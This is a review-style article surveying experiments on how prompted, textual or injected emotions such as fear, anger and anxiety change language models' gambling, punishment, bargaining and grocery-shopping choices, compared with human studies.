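Models resemble people most closely in framing effects. Models that answer without extended reasoning show the effect in risky choices, often more strongly than people do, and even reasoning models show it when giving advice. Models also favor existing policies, as people do, though the cause may differ. Their underweighting of rare events resembles that of people only on average. Their choices show almost no loss aversion by the textbook standard. When they rate feelings about gains and losses in isolation, they rate gains as stronger, which reverses the usual asymmetry.

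Rewording a problem often moved models' answers by tens of percentage points, while most models treated plain gambles much as an expected-value calculation would. Models may therefore pick up biases attached to wording more readily than biases about amounts of money, but this is only a conjecture because the experiments used different models and tasks. If this is right, a frightening paragraph before a gamble could affect a model considerably, because it changes the surrounding words but not the amounts.

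## Do fear and anger change how models take risks?

A prompt that tells a model to act afraid or angry can greatly change its choices between gambles. Without that instruction, the changes are usually smaller and vary by model, and anger had no reliable average effect in an experiment on repeated gambling.

### Snakes, old friends and slot machines

Early experiments closely followed the methods of human psychology studies. In *Risk and prosocial behavioural cues elicit human-like response patterns from AI chatbots*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to imagine finding a snake in the backyard or meeting an old friend in the street, then asked it an investment question. They ran 144 separate chats with each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, divided among fear, joy and control conditions.

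On the study's measure of risk-taking, GPT-4 averaged 1.56 after the snake prompt, 2.08 in the control condition and 2.25 after the old friend prompt. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.06, 1.67 and 1.58 in the same three conditions. In a parallel experiment with 150 people, those who imagined the snake also took less risk.

Zhao and colleagues considered whether the chatbots were simply using psychological theory to give the expected answer. They thought this unlikely because both models could describe how emotions affect decisions, yet GPT-4 seemed to respond more strongly. For fear, however, the average drop from the control condition was larger in GPT-3.5 (0.60) than in GPT-4 (0.52), which weakens their argument. Even a stronger response in GPT-4 could just mean that it was better at inferring what the experimenters wanted.

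*Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023) describes a test of learning over repeated choices. GPT-3.5 first wrote about something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a neutral fact. After each of nine such texts, it played 200 ten-round games, choosing each round between two slot machines whose average payouts it had to discover. It explored more and earned less after anxious texts than after happy ones. However, its earnings after anxious and neutral texts did not differ significantly, so the happy texts may have caused much of the gap in earnings.

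In the revised version of the paper, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) left out the slot machines but added an important control. They started with twelve models and kept the six that answered an anxiety questionnaire consistently. They measured how often these models gave stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions, such as assuming that a grandfather rather than his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone.

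Compared with no introductory text, anxious texts multiplied the odds of a stereotyped answer by about 1.9 and neutral texts by about 2.0, in a regression that also included the questionnaire score each text produced. Higher scores went with somewhat more stereotyping, but most of the increase seems to have come from adding any text at all. If anxious texts had been compared only with no text, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of anxiety.

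### Prompted fear and injected fear

Tak and colleagues studied emotion and risk in much more detail and induced each emotion in two ways. The simpler way was to tell the model to pretend to be a human feeling the emotion. For fear, the prompt included statements about not feeling safe, wanting to hide and expecting the worst. Words such as "highly" set the strength of the emotion.

The other way changes the model's internal activity and leaves the prompt alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Researchers can compare the hidden states for fearful and neutral writing and find a direction that separates them, called an emotion vector. Tak and colleagues found theirs using GoEmotions, a collection of texts with emotion labels. While the model made its decision, they added the vector to the hidden state at two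 layers:

h<sub>new</sub> = h + k · v/‖v‖

Here h is the original hidden state, v is the emotion vector, ‖v‖ is its length and k is the strength of the injection. Researchers call this technique steering. The model receives a question about money that doesn't mention fear.

Most of the main results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model. In the basic task, the model chose between a certain sum of $10 to $100 and a 30% to 70% chance of a larger one. The gamble's expected value was always within 15% of the certain sum. For example, it might choose between $20 for certain and a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average.

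### How the choice model separates caution from pessimism

A frightened person might refuse a gamble because she cares less about the extra money or because she treats the odds as worse than they are. Tak and colleagues used a standard economic model with separate parameters for these two effects.

The value of x dollars is

u(x) = x<sup>ρ</sup>.

This is the same kind of power function that Marks and Vollberg fitted to models' feeling ratings. Here, a ρ below 1 makes a large but uncertain prize less attractive.

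The weight given to a probability p follows a formula introduced by the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)<sup>α</sup>].

If α and β are both 1, then w(p) = p, and the chooser uses the stated probability. A higher β lowers the weight of every probability between 0 and 1, like a general pessimism about winning. α controls the shape of the distortion. With β at 1, an α below 1 gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

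For a gamble that pays G with probability p, against a certain sum S, the difference in value is

ΔU = w(p) · G<sup>ρ</sup> − S<sup>ρ</sup>.

The chance of taking the gamble is 1/(1 + exp[−(τΔU + b)]), where τ measures how closely choices follow the difference in value, ΔU, and b measures a general tendency toward or away from gambling.

Tak and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble has an expected value of $10. Ignoring b and any randomness, a chooser with undistorted probabilities and a ρ of 1 compares 0.1 × 100 = 10 with 5, and takes the gamble. For other values of ρ, she takes it only if

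0.1 × 100<sup>ρ</sup> > 5<sup>ρ</sup>, or equivalently 20<sup>ρ</sup> > 10.

This requires ρ to be above ln 10/ln 20, or about 0.77. At a ρ of 0.7, the gamble is worth 2.51 and the certain $5 is worth 3.09, so she refuses the gamble.

Pessimism can produce the same refusal. If ρ and α stay at 1 but β rises to 1.5, a 10% chance gets a weight of 3.2%. The gamble is then worth $3.16, less than the certain $5. A single refusal therefore isn't enough to tell the two reasons apart, but choices across many sums and probabilities can be.

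### What fear and anger did to the gambles

With reasoning turned on and no emotion induced, Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely. It refused gambles worth less than the certain sum and accepted those worth more, with a sharp switch from refusing to accepting. Its fitted ρ and loss aversion (λ) were both about 1, and its probability weights were nearly accurate. Not all models are this neutral. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated lottery choices with survey data and found ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini more risk-averse than the human respondents.

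The two ways of inducing fear had very different effects on Qwen3-4B:

| Measure | No emotion | Prompted fear | Injected fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble or certain sum | Follows expected value | Almost never gambles | Gambles less, but still prefers better gambles |
| Value of money (ρ) | About 1 | Extreme and unstable | Falls from about 0.95 to 0.8 as strength rises |
| Loss aversion (lambda) | About 1 | No estimate possible | Rises from about 1 to 1.5 as strength rises |

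Prompting the model to show fear, even mild fear, nearly stopped it from gambling. Prompting it to show anger made it gamble more, even when the gambles were worth less than the certain sum. Injecting fear or anger shifted its choices in the same directions, but by less.

The near-total refusal under prompted fear is less extreme than it sounds, because none of these gambles was worth more than 15% above the certain sum. A perfectly consistent chooser with a ρ of 0.7 would have refused them all. A separate task with coin flips provides better evidence. The model could accept or reject an even chance of winning one sum or losing another, each between $5 and $14. With prompted fear it rejected every flip, including one to win $14 or lose $5, which someone with the textbook lambda of 2.25 would accept.

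Injected fear, by contrast, would barely affect the $100 example through ρ alone. At a ρ of 0.8, the gamble is worth 3.98 and the certain $5 is worth 3.62, so a chooser would still take the gamble. But injected fear also made the model give too little weight to small and moderate probabilities. At the same ρ, treating the 10% chance as 9% would reverse the choice.

Tak and colleagues call the injected shifts more human-like because they are gradual and the model still responds to the payoffs. That is a fair description of the pattern, but it is harder to say whether the size of the shifts is human-like, because the effect of brief fear on people's lottery choices is uncertain.

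Injection was also less reliable than prompting. Its effects varied across tasks and models. In Olmo 3 7B, another open-weight reasoning model, Tak and colleagues' estimates of ρ differed more clearly between emotions with prompting than with injection. Very strong injections made choices less responsive to expected value.

One transcript suggests that some of what looks like caution under a strong injection of fear may just be confusion. In it, a larger model, Qwen3-8B, received such an injection while choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It wrote repeatedly that it was shaking, misread the question as asking which option was worse, and reasoned in circles before choosing the $100.

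### Reasoning makes models more consistent and easier to sway

Tak and colleagues also tested whether models' preferences were coherent at all. They used four conditions from economic theory, which together allow a chooser's preferences to be described by expected utility:

- **Completeness:** The model can compare any two options, and its answer doesn't depend on their order.
- **Transitivity:** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
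- **Continuity:** As a gamble's odds improve, it switches from the certain sum to the gamble once, at a single point.
- **Independence:** Mixing the same third outcome into both options doesn't reverse its preference.

Reasoning models met these conditions more often than models that answered immediately. Both methods of inducing emotion lowered the scores modestly, and stronger inductions lowered them more. Researchers disagree about whether emotion disrupts people's preferences or replaces them with different ones. In these models it seems to do some of both, since fear shifted choices in a consistent direction but also made them slightly less coherent.

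A model's choices can be coherent but still odd. With no emotion induced, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a gamble with known 50:50 odds to one with unknown odds. It would also pay $7.89 on average for items such as mugs and notebooks but sell them for $5.17, whereas people usually demand more to give up an item than they would pay for it.

When models answered without reasoning, their choices hardly depended on the payoffs, and they often took about as many bad gambles as good ones. Fear and anger sometimes moved these choices in the expected direction. With reasoning, the same kinds of models followed expected value more closely and showed clearer emotional shifts. The weaker shifts without reasoning are therefore poor evidence of robustness to emotion, because fear can do little to distort how a model weighs payoffs if the model ignores them.

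Emotion appears to act partly through the model's reasoning. When Tak and colleagues injected an emotion while the model reasoned but not while it wrote its final answer, its choices shifted about as much as when they injected it throughout. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, found that in strategic games, step-by-step reasoning increased the average effect of injected emotion in 18 of 23 small models. They suggest that an early disturbance can build up as the model reasons from its own previous sentences.

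### Is a frightened model just following instructions?

The main objection to the results from prompting is that a model told to pretend to be afraid is following instructions when it refuses a gamble. The models' written reasoning supports this objection.

In one transcript from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B had to choose the morally better of two actions. The first would save one life for certain. The second had a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. Because the second action always saves at least three people, caution gives no reason to reject it. The model calculated that the second action would save 3.5 lives on average, but then reasoned that the user had asked it to pretend to be afraid, and chose to save one.

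Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern when choosing between $20 and $30. Told to pretend to be angry, it answered that it was indifferent, reasoning that an angry person might not care. With injected anger and no instruction to pretend, it chose the $30.

These models were performing an emotion, and they sometimes followed a popular idea of it rather than how people behave in experiments. For instance, experiments suggest that sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds, but prompted sadness made Qwen3-4B slightly more averse to them. Injected sadness made it less averse.

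The test for emotional bias requires emotional material that is irrelevant to the decision. An instruction to act afraid is relevant, because the model can infer from it what kind of answer the user wants. Prompted fear therefore shows what a model has learned about frightened people, probably from human writing, but it can't show that fear distorts the model's own recommendations. The snake experiment has a weaker form of the same problem, since asking a chatbot to imagine a frightening event just before an investment question hints that the two are connected.

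Instead of instructing the model to act on an emotion, researchers can give it an emotional text or inject an emotion vector. But the text may still hint at what the experimenter expects, and the vector may carry information besides the emotion.

### Anger in the Iowa Gambling Task

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models emotional text without telling them to act on it. The models played the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists designed to study how people learn from wins and losses. The player starts with a $2,000 loan and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how the decks differ.

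| Deck | Win per card | Penalties | Result in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent and smaller | Loss |
| B | $100 | Rare and larger | Loss |
| C | $50 | Frequent and smaller | Gain |
| D | $50 | Rare and larger | Gain |

A good player learns to give up the larger wins of A and B for the better long-run results of C and D. In a 2008 experiment by Marieke de Vries and colleagues, people in a happy mood improved faster early in the game than people in a sad mood.

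To induce an emotion, Ho and colleagues first asked each model to describe a scene that would produce that emotion, without naming it. One scene for anger was about a friend who lost a job to someone who had never contributed anything. They then put the scene into a new conversation as the model's own answer when asked how it was feeling, and explained the rules of the game. They did not tell the model to let the scene affect its choices. Three people who read 80 of the scenes identified the intended emotion 95% of the time on average.

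Four models played the game, each with three agent designs, which determine what the model sees and writes between choices. The Query design shows the model all past results before each choice. ReAct has it write a short piece of reasoning for each choice. Reflexion has it keep a brief memory of lessons and revise it during play. Every combination of model and design ran with 18 random seeds. The seeds fixed the sequence of wins and penalties, so the neutral and angry versions faced the same cards.

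Anger had no reliable average effect. Ho and colleagues made 48 comparisons between neutral and angry agents, using three scores based on deck choice and one based on profit. Only two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Both involved Qwen3-4B with the ReAct design, and its profit fell from 18% of the initial loan to roughly zero. The table shows the change in profit under anger for every combination, in percentage points.

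| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | +4.7 | +5.6 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.4 | −18.2 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.2 | −0.4 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.2 | −5.3 | −19.6 |

Anger lowered profit in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the average change across all 12 was a drop of 6.4 points. If anger made no difference and the combinations were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. But the combinations share the same sequences of cards, so they aren't fully independent, and this is only a hint that anger may do some harm.

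The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With the Reflexion design, it could not reliably detect changes smaller than about three or four choices in every 20. Also, five of the twelve combinations had not learned to favor the good decks over the first 40 rounds even without anger, so they showed little good judgment that anger could impair.

Ho and colleagues found no general effect, so they looked for narrower ones. GPT-oss-20b with the Reflexion design usually recovered from a bad first 20 rounds, but less so when angry, which suggests that anger made it less responsive to penalties. Anger also made Qwen2.5-7B with the Query design settle on a deck (choose it three times in a row) about 11 rounds earlier.

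The Qwen2.5 result (p = 0.0003) would remain significant after correcting for all twelve combinations tested. With the same design, however, GPT-oss-20b settled on a choice later in the anger condition. These results don't show that anger generally makes models commit too early, and the changes in exploration did not consistently lead to worse choices afterward.

### Does the emotion matter, or just the disturbance?

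Injection uses no instruction, but adding any large vector to a model's hidden state might change its choices. Lin and colleagues checked this by comparing emotion vectors with random ones. They tested their 23 small models, of at most about 4 billion parameters, in seven kinds of games involving cooperation, bidding and bargaining. For each choice, they measured how far the injection shifted the model's answer, as a share of the possible range, and how much of that shift was in the direction human studies predict.

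When Qwen3-4B reasoned step by step, emotion vectors moved its choices by an average of 24% of the range, but the net movement in the direction seen in humans was only 1.4%. Random vectors moved its choices by 25%, with a net movement of 0.3% in the human direction. Across all the models, the largest average movement in the human direction was 7.4%. The emotion vectors therefore had some human-like effect in some models, but most of the movement was no greater than random vectors would cause.

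The result for fear is especially hard to interpret because the fear vector may not have induced much fear. In a separate check on Qwen2.5 models, Lin and colleagues injected each emotion at one layer at a time and asked the model to label its current state. At a strength of 1, the anger vector made "anger" the leading answer at 20 of 88 layers, but the fear vector never made "fear" the leading answer. The games used strengths from 0.6 to 1.5, though across a third of the layers at once.

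Disturbance alone is a less convincing explanation of the gambling results from Tak and colleagues, because injected fear and anger moved risk-taking in opposite directions. It could still explain some of the inconsistency in their results across models and tasks.

In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had Gemma 3 12B play a bank's silver trader while another bank's agent asked it to help manipulate the price. Its participation rose from 5% to 25% when the requests mentioned possible losses. Margolin then recorded the internal states that loss-related texts produced and injected them throughout the simulation, and the model refused every request. But when the model faced one isolated decision, it agreed to take part in 37 of 40 replies with these states injected, compared with 1 of 10 without injection and none of 10 with a random state. The study is unfinished and covers only one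 model, but it suggests that an injected state can make a model more cautious over a long task and less cautious in a single choice.

The most specific effect of injected fear comes from a task about safety instead of money. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes and decides whether to mark the buildings unsafe. Zhou derived a fear vector from emotional photographs that showed no structural damage. Injecting it raised the number of unsafe buildings the model caught from 10 of 37 (27.0%) to 28 (75.7%). Random and happiness vectors had no significant effect, and subtracting the fear vector made the model stop marking any buildings unsafe.

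Using separate measures, Zhou found that fear made the model somewhat worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones and sharply reduced the amount of evidence it required before raising an alarm. The published statistics imply that the model also wrongly marked 10 of the 28 other buildings as unsafe, up from none.

Fear seems to make the model more cautious here, but the vector might represent danger in general, in which case the model could simply perceive the building as more dangerous. This explanation is less plausible for gambles where the prompt states the exact chance of winning. The best evidence that fear alone makes a model more cautious about money is therefore Tak and colleagues' injection experiment, in which ρ fell from about 0.95 to 0.8. That is a moderate shift in one small model, and much weaker than the effect of instructing the same model to act afraid, which made it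 refuse to gamble almost entirely.

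## Does anger make models punish and bargain as people do?

Anger had no reliable average effect when models gambled with cards, but that task gives them nobody to blame. Anger usually concerns wrongdoing, so a better test of its effects is a game in which one player can pay to punish another for being unfair.

In third-party punishment, an observer pays to punish unfairness that did not harm her. Two players have earned 30 points together. Player 1 decides how to split them, and Player 2 has to accept. The observer has 10 points of her own and can pay a set cost, from 0 to 9 points, to cut Player 1's earnings to zero. Suppose Player 1 keeps 18 points and gives away 12, and punishing costs 5.

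| Observer's choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Observer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Punish | 0 | 12 | 5 |

Punishing does not help Player 2, and the observer will not meet either player again. An observer who cared only about her own points would never give any up to punish, but people often do.

### What models did as observers

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used this game to compare 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults across 796,100 decisions. The agents were copies of only four models, with 1,017 each of GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. According to the version of the paper posted in December 2025, each copy received a description of one human participant, including age, gender and scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice.

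In the main experiment, everyone played 60 rounds, one for each combination of six splits (from 15:15 to 20:10) and ten costs. They reported their emotions after seeing the split and again after deciding. Each time, they gave two numbers from −100 to 100, one for valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and one for arousal (how intense it was). These numbers can't distinguish anger from disgust or fear, which can also be intense and unpleasant, so the "outrage" in the title is an interpretation.

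The models punished far more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times higher for o3-mini than for people, and 45 times higher for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished 30% of the time, for example, o3-mini would punish about 83% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 95%. People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models accepted 15:15 splits but punished 16:14 splits at a high rate, and that rate hardly changed up to 20:10.

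The table compares people and models on three further measures. The first is the correlation between valence and punishment for unfair splits, with cost held constant. The second is the effect of a higher cost on punishment, where negative numbers mean that it discouraged punishment. The third is calculated from the published coefficients of a follow-up experiment that left out the emotion questions in one condition.

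| Group | Valence and punishment | Effect of cost | Odds of punishing when asked about emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | −0.29 | 2 times higher |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | −0.23 | 2 times higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | −0.18 | 5.5 times higher |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | −0.09 | 11 times higher |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | +0.14 | 170 times higher |

Reported emotion predicted punishment in every group, and much more strongly in three of the models than in people. The character descriptions may explain some of this, because a copy described as very sensitive to injustice might report stronger feelings and punish more without the feelings causing the punishment.

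People punished less when punishing cost more, even though the highest possible cost was worth about one US cent. GPT-3.5 did the opposite. The reasoning models responded more like people, but were still less sensitive to cost.

Liu and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict each decision and measured how much each factor contributed to the predictions. Valence accounted for 41% to 43% of the total in the reasoning models and 21% in people. These shares are hard to interpret because unfairness and unpleasant feelings rise together, and the method can attribute the same effect to either.

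### What asking about emotions changed

The paper's main causal evidence comes from the follow-up experiment, in which asking people and all four models to report their emotions made them punish more. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' choices may arise from an intermediate emotional state rather than a fixed rule.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. A separate group of people solved simple arithmetic problems on the same grid instead of reporting emotions, and they did not punish more than before. This control has results only for people. The control is at least as necessary for models, because any added text can change their answers, as the neutral texts did in the stereotyping experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues. A question about feelings also implies that the split should provoke them.

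Across the four models in the table, the more closely a model's emotion reports tracked its punishment, the less asking for a report changed its behavior. GPT-3.5's reports barely predicted what it did, yet asking for them raised its odds of punishing about 170-fold. The weak correlation may be partly because GPT-3.5 reported unpleasant feelings even after equal splits, so its reports varied less. Four models are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern suggests that asking about emotion can change behavior other than through the emotion the model reports.

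### Bargaining with a model told to be angry

Two older games test fairness when the players' own money is at stake. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A second player who wanted only money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones, as *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) points out.

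Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024), in *EAI*, had eleven models play both games after prompting them to feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness. Some prompts gave no cause for the emotion, some blamed the other player and some blamed an outside event. Only the outside event makes the emotion incidental. The table shows how each emotion changed ultimatum players' behavior in the human studies that Mozikov and colleagues used, and how many of the eleven models changed in the same direction when prompted in English.

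| Emotion | People's acceptance of offers | Models that match | Size of people's offers | Models that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Falls | 11 | Rises | 2 |
| Disgust | Rises | 0 | Falls | 7 |
| Fear | Rises | 4 | Rises | 5 |
| Happiness | Falls | 4 | Falls | 3 |
| Sadness | Falls | 10 | Rises | 6 |

All eleven models accepted fewer offers when angry, as people do. But all eleven also accepted fewer when disgusted, and ten did when sad. They may have treated most unpleasant emotions as a reason to refuse, in which case their match with people isn't specific to anger. When making offers, angry people became more generous, but nine of the models became less generous.

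Across both games and all five emotions, the models' behavior shifted in the same direction as people's in 73 of 165 comparisons, which is no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral matched people most often, in 9 of 15 comparisons each. GPT-4, whose offers changed little under most emotions, matched in only 4. The human benchmark is uncertain, because Tak and colleagues cite research in which disgust makes people reject more offers, not fewer.

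The models looked more human in repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Anger and fear led to more betrayal, particularly in larger models, and happiness led to more cooperation, in line with human experiments. In a public goods game, players choose how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The proprietary models tended to keep more for themselves when prompted with anger or disgust.

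### Results from newer models

Tak and colleagues came closest to a replication, using similar prompts and injected emotion vectors on newer open-weight models. For the ultimatum game, they induced sadness and disgust, not anger. Both emotions made most of the models reject more unfair offers. They suspect the result was so consistent because the game is famous and the training data describe how emotions affect players.

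The anger tests used short legal cases, such as one in which a car salesman hides a defect that later costs the buyer $1,000. With reasoning turned on, injected anger tended to make models assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment, as it does in people. With reasoning off, the effect shrank, vanished or reversed in some models. Anger also often made models recommend more public assistance for people in financial trouble, whereas angry people recommend less. The anger vector may therefore include some sympathy for victims.

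In Lin and colleagues' experiments, injected emotions moved small models furthest in the human direction when the models were responders in the ultimatum game. Zamba2-2.7B's answers moved by about a third of the possible range in the expected direction, but Qwen3-4B's moved by only 5% to 8%. The game may exaggerate the resemblance to people. If a model normally accepts almost every offer, any disturbance can only push it toward rejection, which is also the direction expected from human studies for several unpleasant emotions. Lin and colleagues' results for random vectors don't rule this out because they are averaged over all the games.

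Retaliation would be a more direct sign of anger, and Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found none. Qwen2.5 models of six sizes played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. After seeing the contributions, a player could pay one token to take three from someone else. This option raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in people, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 in the models. At three sizes, players who had given more were punished more, the reverse of what anger at freeloaders would produce. The largest model did punish low contributors more.

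More recent models still expect too much punishment from others. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) described 450 everyday violations of social norms, such as taking credit for a coworker's work, and asked how observers would feel and act. They compared answers from 871 people with those of six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models predicted more punishment than people did. The disagreement was greatest when the observer was a stranger, and people expected strangers to do nothing about 60% of the time. In several models, predicted punishment also rose more steeply with the strength of the observer's emotion than it did in people's answers.

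### Emotion or a fairness rule?

These results have two possible explanations. An unfair split might activate something like anger inside the model, which then causes it to punish. Or the model might apply a rule such as "punish unequal splits" and separately report the emotion that usually accompanies unfairness in human writing. Either process would make reported emotion correlate with punishment.

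The behavior in *Outraged AI* looks more like a rule. The models treated 16:14 and 20:10 splits almost alike and gave little weight to cost, and Liu and colleagues compare this to a learned rule that models apply by default. A transcript in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) shows DeepSeek-V3 paying $5 to punish an 18:12 split. The model cited unfairness and its own "high moral identity," but reported an almost neutral valence of −0.05.

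Rai and colleagues found a steep link between emotion and punishment, but this doesn't favor either reading, because ratings of how wrong an act was showed the same pattern. Models can also become fairer without any change in emotion. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that injecting a generosity direction taken from the dictator game shifted choices in the ultimatum game toward fairness.

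The best evidence for an emotional cause is Tak and colleagues' legal cases, where injected anger changed the recommended punishment while the facts stayed the same. Three changes to the punishment game would separate the two readings more clearly:

- **Unrelated anger:** Give the model an angry text about something else before it sees the split. If emotion drives punishment, the model should punish more. A fairness rule predicts no change.
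- **Less anger:** Subtract an anger vector while the model decides. If it is following a rule, its emotion report should become milder but its choices should stay the same.
- **A different question:** Ask for a fairness rating or the answer to a sum instead of an emotion report. If punishment rises just as much, the emotion report isn't what matters.

In the second test, researchers would also have to confirm that subtracting an anger vector hadn't changed the model's fairness ratings. The vector may also represent wrongdoing, so subtracting it could make the split seem less unfair.

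### When paying to punish is a mistake

Even a perfect match with people would not show that a model has an emotional bias, because anger at an unfair split arises from the decision itself. *Outraged AI* did not test the effect of unrelated anger.

Costly punishment is not always irrational. It can sustain cooperation in human groups that would otherwise collapse. Rejecting a low offer loses money but is reasonable for someone who values fairness enough. People's motives also vary. In the economic model of *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), responders reject positive offers only if they have some spite, but they demand more if they also consider what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

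Models' disregard for how many points they spend on punishment is more likely to be a mistake. If Player 1 takes 16 points instead of an equal share of 15, and the observer spends 9 points to punish, the three players' combined total falls from 40 points to 15. Models may spend points so freely because the points are worth nothing to them, but the same habit could be expensive in an agent managing someone's money. Models already differ in how freely they punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could use their resources to punish one another. Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

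## Does unrelated emotional text change how models do ordinary tasks?

People mention car crashes, divorces and bad news to an assistant, then ask for something else in the same conversation. Upsetting text can change a model's later choices even when nobody asks the model to act on it. The clearest example is an experiment on grocery shopping. But emotional wording usually makes little difference on questions with one right answer.

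### Trauma stories and an anxiety questionnaire

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory that measures how anxious a person feels at the moment. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense," each rated from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much so). Total scores run from 20 to 80, and in people a score of 45 or more counts as high anxiety.

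GPT-4 answered each item in a separate prompt. In one condition, the prompt contained only the instructions and the item. In another, a first-person story of roughly 300 words about a traumatic event came before the item. In a third, the prompt included both the story and one of five relaxation exercises. The table shows the average score after each story and the range of scores across the five exercises.

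| Story | Score after the story | Score after story and relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | Not tested |
| Car accident | 61.6 | 34–49 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 31–46 |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 37–53 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 31–53 |
| Military trauma | 77.2 | 45–70 |

The stories raised the average score from 30.8 to 67.8, and the relaxation exercises lowered it to 44.4, reversing just under two-thirds of the rise. The most effective exercise was one GPT-4 itself had written for chatbots. Length alone doesn't explain these changes. A neutral text about two-chamber legislatures raised the score less than any trauma story did, and a passage from a vacuum cleaner manual lowered it less than any relaxation exercise did.

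The scores show that GPT-4's answers about itself follow the emotional content of the text before them, but not that it felt anxious. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" only as a metaphor. The scores may not even describe the model's own state, because the stories are in the first person and a model that reads "I am tense" right after a story may be answering for the narrator.

The questionnaire also can't show whether the model's decisions changed. Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest adding relaxation texts to conversations to reduce anxiety and the biases associated with it, but they didn't measure bias. Their evidence linking anxiety to bias comes partly from *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, which found GPT-3.5 more biased after anxious texts than after happy ones. That comparison doesn't show whether anxious texts lead to more bias than neutral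 ones.

### Finishing sentences after sad text

Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues at TU Dresden added a simple test of behavior in *Large language models as models of human psychopathology* (2026). They used standard psychological texts to induce seven states, including sadness, anger and stress, in six models, among them GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The research center's own account, EKFZ for Digital Health's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), reports that the models' ratings of their own states changed and that they completed sentences more negatively after the sadness text. everyeye.it's *I Chatbot possono provare tristezza e paura?* describes more negative readings of ambiguous situations, but the center's account mentions only the sentence completions.

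Wekenborg told Nautilus, in *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), that the sadness text made models report sadness but not disgust or anger. Larger models were easier to influence than smaller ones. She also said that a mindfulness exercise removed the negative completions. However, an outside expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026) pointed out that the team had measured those completions in only one model. He added that reported sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels after the exercise.

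Negative completions are also weak evidence of bias, because an unfinished sentence has no correct ending. In ordinary writing, a sad passage makes a sad ending more likely, so a model that keeps the same tone is predicting text as it was trained to in pretraining. Wekenborg accepts that the models may instead recognize the study's design and give the expected answer.

### Grocery shopping after a trauma story

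A better test gives the model a practical task unrelated to the story. Ziv Ben-Zion, Zohar Elyoseph and two colleagues ran such a test in *Inducing state anxiety in LLM agents reproduces human-like biases in consumer decision-making* (2026). SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026) describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers set up ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as shopping agents in a simulated Walmart store. Each agent first read a story about a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster, an assault or military combat. It then had to fill a grocery basket on a budget of $27, $54 or $108. Every combination of model, budget and story ran 50 times, for a total of 2,250 runs. Another 450 runs used neutral passages instead, on topics such as a legislature or a calm morning walk.

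The researchers then scored each basket from 0 to 1 for healthiness, using a measure adapted from British and European nutrition ratings. They didn't tell the agents about the score, so the agents couldn't optimize for it.

After the trauma stories, the average score fell by 0.105, and it fell for all three models. The drop ranged from 0.081 after the assault to 0.126 after the ambush, while the neutral passages changed the score by only about 0.007. The researchers describe the result as consistent with how people under stress tend to choose more processed and energy-dense food.

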